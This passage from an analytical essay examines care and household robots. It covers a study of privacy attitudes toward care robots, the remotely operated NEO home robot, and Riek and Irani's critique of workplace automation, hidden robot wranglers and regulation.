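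The paper's discussion section describes a "high likelihood to disclose" health information at home, but in the results home has the lowest score, significantly below both hospital scenes. The scale contained reverse-scored items, which might suggest a mix-up over its direction. The results section is the better guide, because people with higher disclosure scores also tended to rate the robot as more useful, as one would expect if a high score meant willingness to disclose.

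Overall concern was highest in the patient room, though not significantly higher than at home. Only one of the scale's four statements mentions privacy. The others are about feeling unsafe, fearing that something unpleasant will happen, and finding the robot risky, which are understandable concerns for participants who have just watched a patient begin to fall. In a separate test with 93 people, only 29 percent thought physical privacy was at risk in that scene.

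A larger difficulty is that the scenes differ in task and type of failure as well as location. A walking aid that lets the patient fall has failed at its job, while a rehabilitation robot that repeats a secret may still be good at rehabilitation. People might therefore forgive the second robot more easily in any location. Viewers who have just seen a robot about to reveal a secret could also be reluctant to confide in it for that reason alone. To isolate the effect of the home, researchers would have to show the same robot making the same mistake in a hospital and in a living room.

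The finding on human likeness also needs care. Participants could compare three scenes, but each saw only one robot, to avoid overloading them, so they had no other robot's face to compare it with. Using drawings also narrowed the range of human likeness. In the test with 93 people, the animated Moro scored 10 for human likeness and Pepper 24, so two of the three robots looked like machines, and even Geminoid fell to 71. The experiment gives no reason to think that appearance matters much among cartoon robots. It did not test the features that worried Kubota and colleagues, which were cuteness and a robot with the voice of the patient's daughter.

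Across the scenes, people who trusted the robot more tended to think it more useful despite its failure (a correlation of 0.53), and people with more overall concern tended to think it less useful (−0.49). This is consistent with a trade-off, but the correlations cannot show which attitude leads to the other. Someone who likes robots in general might give favorable answers to everything.

Participants only imagined having a stroke, and none of them had to live with the robot. Their answers also record only attitudes, and the paper describes a "privacy paradox" in which people express concern about privacy but do little to protect it. The researchers acknowledged that they had not examined other countries, languages or differences in wealth, and that the disclosure scale was less consistent than is normally accepted. The study was not about dementia, so it cannot show how people with impaired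 judgment would respond.

In the written comments, one participant objected to a robot asking personal questions in front of a waiting room: "That's just wrong." A retired nurse who had also been a patient did not want care from a robot. But a participant who had actually survived a stroke thought a robot at home would have helped, and complained that the human home health worker had mostly sat on the couch. For that person, the realistic alternative to a robot was poor care, so some loss of privacy may have seemed acceptable.

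### A home robot with a remote operator

These concerns can be tested against a product, NEO, a humanoid robot that does housework. Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) announced it in *1X NEO Home Robot Order Today* on 28 October 2025, after Riek's two papers. Its maker, 1X, does not present it as a medical device, but it would work in the same rooms as a care robot and around some of the same people.

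1X's product page, *NEO*, lists two fisheye cameras, four microphones and a memory that retains information to personalize the robot's behavior. According to the page, NEO works autonomously by default. For a chore it has not learned, the owner can schedule a session for a 1X employee to guide it remotely.

Employees played a larger part in early tests. None of the tasks that NEO performed for a Wall Street Journal reporter were autonomous, as Fortune (2025) noted, and the employee who steers it through a virtual-reality headset has access to its cameras. The employee can also hear what is going on in the home, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*. A year after the launch, *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, still described NEO as working under an operator's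 control and gave its price as $20,000.

The Jerusalem Post reported that 1X lets owners use an app to decide when an operator may take control and for which tasks. An operator needs the owner's approval, and owners can have people blurred in the operator's view and mark areas as off limits. Marking a bedroom off limits protects physical privacy as well as informational privacy. Blurring protects less, because it hides a person's body but would not by itself hide letters on the table or mute a conversation about a diagnosis.

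1X is explicit about the privacy-utility trade-off when it sells NEO. Bernt Børnich, its chief executive, presents privacy as a sliding scale on which the robot works better the more data the owner gives up, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. This conflates two uses of the video. An operator has to see the laundry to fold it, but 1X doesn't have to keep the footage for that. It wants to keep the footage because recordings of remotely operated chores become training data, as the Wall Street Journal explained in a video quoted in Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026). Børnich could fairly reply that training will eventually make the operators unnecessary, which would also benefit the owner's privacy. But the owner gives up privacy now for a benefit that comes later and goes to every customer.

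Reports differ somewhat on how much choice owners have. The Jerusalem Post reported that 1X would ask people who preordered NEO to agree to let operators look into their homes and collect training data. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes the company telling customers that they can always opt out of helping to improve NEO. Both could be true if 1X asks for agreement at the start and lets owners withdraw it.

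The company's formal documents from the launch period do little to clarify this. 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025), updated the day before the announcement, covers website visitors, orders and job applicants. It does not mention the robot's cameras, microphones or operators. 1X's *PRE-ORDER TERMS* require the buyer to accept separate terms of sale, which the company presents later, at the time of purchase. A buyer who disliked those terms could withdraw and get the full $200 deposit back.

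The owner has all these controls but may not be the person in front of the camera. Suppose a daughter buys NEO for her father, who has dementia. She schedules the operators and chooses which rooms they may enter. According to the product page, owners can also pilot the robot themselves from anywhere in the world, so she could walk it through his house to check on him. Kubota and colleagues worried about a caregiver's camera, and this one can also follow him into another room. She knows when a stranger is operating the robot, but he may believe he is talking to a machine, as participants in a Wizard of Oz study do, or to her.

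NEO supports the warning about surveillance much more than the warning about manipulation, since filming a home to do the laundry and train software differs from selling meal kits to the people in it. Several of the 2024 participants wanted healthcare robots to follow existing legal protections such as HIPAA. But that law mainly binds healthcare providers, insurers and the firms that work for them, so it would probably not apply to a housework robot that the daughter bought herself.

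## The 2025 paper on robots at work and who bears their failures

NEO's reliance on remote operators is an example of fauxtomation, automation that looks autonomous but depends on hidden human work. Some months before NEO's launch, Riek and Irani (2025) wrote in *The Future Is Rosie?* that many advanced robots in real workplaces also depend on such work. Lilly Irani is a social scientist at UC San Diego who has studied how people produce data for AI and is involved in a labor research center. She and Riek presented the paper in spring 2025 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. *The Future Is Rosie?* rejects five arguments that they often heard from other technologists.

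| Argument for automation | Riek and Irani's reply |
|---|---|
| Nobody wants the jobs that robots take | Exploitation and contempt make many of these jobs bad, and better pay, equipment and control could improve them |
| Labor shortages make robots necessary | Shortages rarely have technological causes, and more often come from low pay, burnout and underfunding |
| Robots will augment workers, not replace them | Workers can end up training their own replacement, and robots built to help often go unused |
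| Automation will create new and better jobs | Job losses have outweighed new jobs for thirty years, and many new jobs consist of tending machines |
| Automation will give everyone more leisure | Employers fill the time saved with other work |

Riek and Irani thought robots were well suited to some jobs, including clearing mines and hazardous waste. They called the paper, "in a sense", a motivated literature review. They took its form from union organizing, where "inoculation" means telling people about a misleading argument and supplying the rebuttal. They therefore chose evidence that supports one side. They mainly had in mind places like North America, where companies have money to spend on automation, and where unions and governments have struggled to restrain them.

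### Hidden workers and hidden failures

Robot wranglers are the people who keep supposedly autonomous robots running. Some control the robot directly, while others follow it around and fix it when it breaks. Wheels and batteries wear out, and bad WiFi can stop a robot. According to Riek and Irani, roboticists know they need wranglers for every demonstration, whether for schoolchildren or world leaders, but rarely talk about it.

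Supermarket self-checkout works much the same way. An employee hurries between the stations, typing override codes and moving items so the scanner can read them. When a machine fails, the employee takes over and generally does more work than if they had served the customer from the start. Customers have to learn the interface and enter their own data. Riek and Irani concluded that management makes customers and frontline workers carry the burden of getting automation to work.

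This arrangement also makes failures harder to see. In an automated recycling plant that Fox and colleagues studied, the AI had trouble with wet bags on rainy days, and workers stepped in to keep the system going. A manager looking only at how much the plant processed would think the AI had managed without help. If a worker failed to step in, the mistake would look like the worker's, which is how a moral crumple zone forms.

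Recording the hidden work would help show who did what, but Riek and Irani cited Lucy Suchman's warning that making such work visible can bring more surveillance and control of workers. The 2014 code's requirement that decisions be reconstructible has this drawback in a workplace, since a log that shows when a human took over from the robot also shows how long that person took.

Riek and Irani wrote that complex chains of subcontractors take value from low-wage workers and complicate accountability. Suppose a hospital rents a delivery robot from one company, and a staffing agency employs its remote operator. If the robot knocks over a patient, the hospital, the rental company and the agency can all blame each other. Content moderation offers a real example, though without robots. Meta faced lawsuits in Ghana over the treatment of moderators who worked for a contractor, Majorel, according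 to Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South*. The moderators alleged cramped housing and exposure to extreme violence. Brookings doubted that lawsuits brought one at a time could prevent such abuses.

The claims about fauxtomation date from early 2025 and depend partly on what robots can do. Riek and Irani acknowledged large advances from foundation models, which are AI models trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks. But they thought robots were nowhere near ready for mass deployment, and they called problems with training data, safety and reliability "possibly insurmountable". *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, December 2026) reported progress on a task that had been one of the hardest for robots. Riek and Irani's assessment now looks too pessimistic about handling household objects, but robots such as NEO still rely on remote operators.

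Riek and Irani thought fauxtomation should ease some fears that robots would spread quickly through workplaces. Better robots would weaken that reassurance because they would need fewer wranglers. Failures would then be easier to trace to the manufacturer, but employers could also do without staff more easily.

### A nursing home, a warehouse and a hospital

Hug is a robot that lifts patients, and it could save care workers from serious back injuries. Riek and Irani, citing research by Wright, described a Japanese nursing home that tried it and put it in a closet within several days. Residents found it uncomfortable, and the staff felt that it took away what they valued most in the job, "caring with one's own hands".

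The authors used Hug as evidence against the promise that robots will augment workers. Staff were free to stop using the machine, and once they did, the residents no longer had to put up with it and nobody needed to establish whose fault the discomfort was. But staff still had to lift the residents, so the risk to their backs remained.

Workers in Amazon's warehouses have much less choice. They wear devices that direct them to robotic shelves, then pick and pack the products. Riek and Irani wrote that software sets the pace, which causes high rates of injury, and that workers cannot learn to anticipate what comes next because the shelves keep moving. Workers have demanded safety breaks and less surveillance. Riek and Irani gave no injury rates, so readers cannot tell from the passage how much more dangerous these warehouses are than others. If the pace causes the injuries, Amazon could prevent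 some of them by slowing the work down, without removing the robots.

Setting the pace through software also makes it harder to hold a manager responsible. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (Qin and Cheon, 2026) explained the labor theorist Richard Edwards's idea of technical control, in which managers build the speed and sequence of work into the machinery, so no supervisor has to tell anyone to hurry. A worker who strains a shoulder therefore has no order to complain about, even though someone at the company chose the speed.

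Amazon, by contrast, has insisted that its robots support workers and that it is creating new jobs alongside them, according to The Edge's *Robot Futures with Annalee Newitz*, which also mentions a plan to automate 75 percent of the company's operations. Amazon could do both, since a warehouse can hire robot technicians while employing fewer people to pick products.

The hospital case comes from the authors' own research. One of them, whom the paper does not name, took a prototype robot to a busy urban hospital in North America after several years of designing it with staff. Physicians, nurses, technicians and assistants tried it, filled in questionnaires and gave interviews. When the team arrived to set up, the first thing a nurse said was, "Oh, you're here to take my job away." Other staff called the robot cute and took selfies with it, including one who was wearing a pin that read "Trust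 Nurses, Not AI".

The slogan came from National Nurses United, the largest nurses' union in the United States. Chris Mills Rodrigo wrote in Tech Policy Press' *AI, Gig Work, and the Future of Nursing* that nurses had rejected AI at work more firmly than the rest of the labor movement. They had reason to take the threat of replacement seriously. In *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*, Perrone (2025) described an AI program called Ana that phones patients before appointments, as well as companies that automate other tasks nurses usually do.

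Riek and Irani reported that workers in both the hospitals and the factories where they had tested robots had significant concerns about losing their jobs. The same workers also suggested ways that robots could improve their conditions. Riek and Irani concluded that pleasing the people who use a robot is not enough, especially if those people think it serves management. Even if researchers design a robot only to fetch supplies, the hospital decides how many nurses to employ once it has one.

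### The evidence in favor of robots

Engineers often justify robots by saying they will do "dull, dirty and dangerous" work. Nakajima, Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues (2026), in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous*, examined 919 robotics publications that used the phrase. Only 2.7 percent defined any of the three words, and only 8.7 percent named specific jobs. This supports Riek and Irani's complaint that technologists judge other people's work without knowing much about it.

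Nakajima and colleagues at the Robotics and AI Institute nevertheless wanted to keep the phrase as a starting point for discussion. They pointed out that official records miss up to 70 percent of workplace injuries by some estimates, because workers may fear reporting an injury or be unable to afford time off. Caregiving and healthcare also carry a higher risk of muscle and joint disorders. Robots could therefore prevent more harm than official records would lead people to expect, including in jobs that outsiders consider merely dull. This is a good reason to redesign a machine like Hug with the care workers instead of giving up on it.

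Hospitals have had more success with delivery robots. Robinson (2024), in *You’ve Got Moxi*, reported that a robot called Moxi, which runs errands such as taking blood samples to the lab, had saved staff at two Illinois hospitals almost 9,500 hours in ten months, or about four eight-hour shifts a day. That time is valuable, since two-thirds of the 18,000 nurses in a survey Robinson cited said they lacked time for patients. But the total doesn't show whether the saved hours gave nurses more time with patients or led the hospitals to schedule fewer nurses.

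The labor shortage argument for robots is stronger than Riek and Irani allowed. Davoyan (2025), in *Why automation is the medicine that hospitals and the healthcare system needs*, wrote that American hospitals must hire at least 200,000 nurses a year. Riek and Irani would prefer higher pay, which might attract more nurses, but a hospital can raise pay and also buy a robot to carry blood samples. Their objection is stronger when the technology replaces care itself. Companies promoted chatbots as a response to the shortage of mental health workers, and some of the chatbots encouraged people with eating disorders to starve themselves.

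Research on employment gives mixed results. Nakajima and colleagues cited Acemoglu and Restrepo's study of American data from 1990 to 2007, which suggested that robots reduced the share of people in work, particularly among those without college degrees. Credenza Health's *What Is a Robot Nurse?* mentions a review that found robots increased employment and retention in Japanese nursing homes. This account is second-hand and deserves less weight, but the result is plausible in a sector that struggles to keep staff.

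Riek and Irani's best evidence against augmentation comes from offices. Personnel staff at the bank JP Morgan Chase and perfumers at the fragrance company Symrise worked closely with AI tools meant to assist them. After a year, they had trained the tools and unwittingly automated key parts of their own jobs. *AI, Jobs, and the Automation Trap* (2025) likewise found little evidence that the principles of human-centered AI, which favors helping workers over replacing them, had influenced patents or practice. But patents are an imperfect measure, because an employer can use an ordinary machine in a way that helps its workers.

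Supporters of automation also put their hopes in retraining. The roboticist Magnus Egerstedt, dean of engineering at UC Irvine, argued in Mondaq's *Conversations with the Industry* that people would still have to set up, program and maintain robots, and that industry needed to invest in new skills for workers. Riek and Irani would doubt that companies will pay for this. They cited a McKinsey survey of more than 300 executives in which most thought retraining was extremely important but very few had invested in it.

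### Worker control and regulation

Riek and Irani give an example of augmentation working. At the Treuhand workshop in Chemnitz, Germany, managers send specifications to workers who trained as apprentices, and the workers decide how to use advanced machine tools to make the part. Managers don't check the quality until just before shipment. Strong unions help the workers keep this control. At Caterpillar and John Deere in the United States, managers specified the process in detail and machinists carried it out. When cutting the material revealed a flaw in the design, the distance between the two groups made it harder to fix.

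The journalist Simon Head, who made the comparison, thought this difference helped explain the higher quality of German machining. His comparison can't establish that, because it covers only a few companies in two countries and German workers also have different training. But the mechanism is plausible, and it would apply to safety as well as quality, since the person who notices the fault has the authority to act on it.

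Riek and Irani wanted workers to have more say over automation, including research on it, because workers know best what they value in a job and what they would change. Their input can also serve as oversight. In the interview study *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots*, most participants who discussed possible uses of a robot immediately named obstacles to using one in their workplace. It would help a hospital to hear about such obstacles before it signs a contract.

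Giving workers control over robots only partly protects other people. Care workers might reject a lifting robot that a resident would prefer to use, or accept one that saves them effort but frightens the residents. A father at home with NEO and the daughter who looks after him have no union. The power to stop a robot can prevent further injuries, but it doesn't compensate people who have already been hurt.

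Riek and Irani were critical of what governments and industries had so far offered on regulation. They cited critics who call ethical AI principles "useless" and wrote that policies to protect workers had made slow progress outside the European Union, often because of industry lobbying. This is a change of emphasis from the 2014 code. The 2025 paper is a better guide to Riek's views on regulation than the interview in Patringenaru (2026), *Puppy Bots and Bot Tour Guides*, which is about teaching students to build robots that interact with people.

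Riek and Irani called on researchers to slow down the development of automation so that more people could shape it. Researchers can do this in their own laboratories, but Riek and Irani also described companies racing to adopt AI for fear of falling behind. If a university waited for nurses to agree to a robot, a company could still sell one to hospitals. Slower development would require a law or a union contract that bound companies too.

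Kate Darling, a robotics ethicist and one of Nakajima's co-authors, has made a similar argument about incentives. In Nextgov's *Robotics ethicist calls for stronger US guardrails as automation accelerates* (2026), Darling said that companies are rewarded for profit and for being first to market, so support for displaced workers depends on public policy, which Darling considered inadequate in the United States. Darling denied that regulation slows innovation. Mondaq's summary of interviews with four people, including Egerstedt and the chief legal officer of Boston Dynamics, described safety, regulation and accountability as "playing catch-up" with robots that move and learn.

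Public bodies could close some of this gap through procurement and permits. Lina Moe and Clinton Andrews recommended in 2026 that local governments use both to set requirements for staffing, data practices and incident reporting, according to Rutgers' *Prof. Andrews and Lina Moe*. A public hospital's contract for a delivery robot could similarly let nurses withdraw the robot from a ward, state which company pays if it injures someone, and require the supplier to disclose how often remote operators take over.
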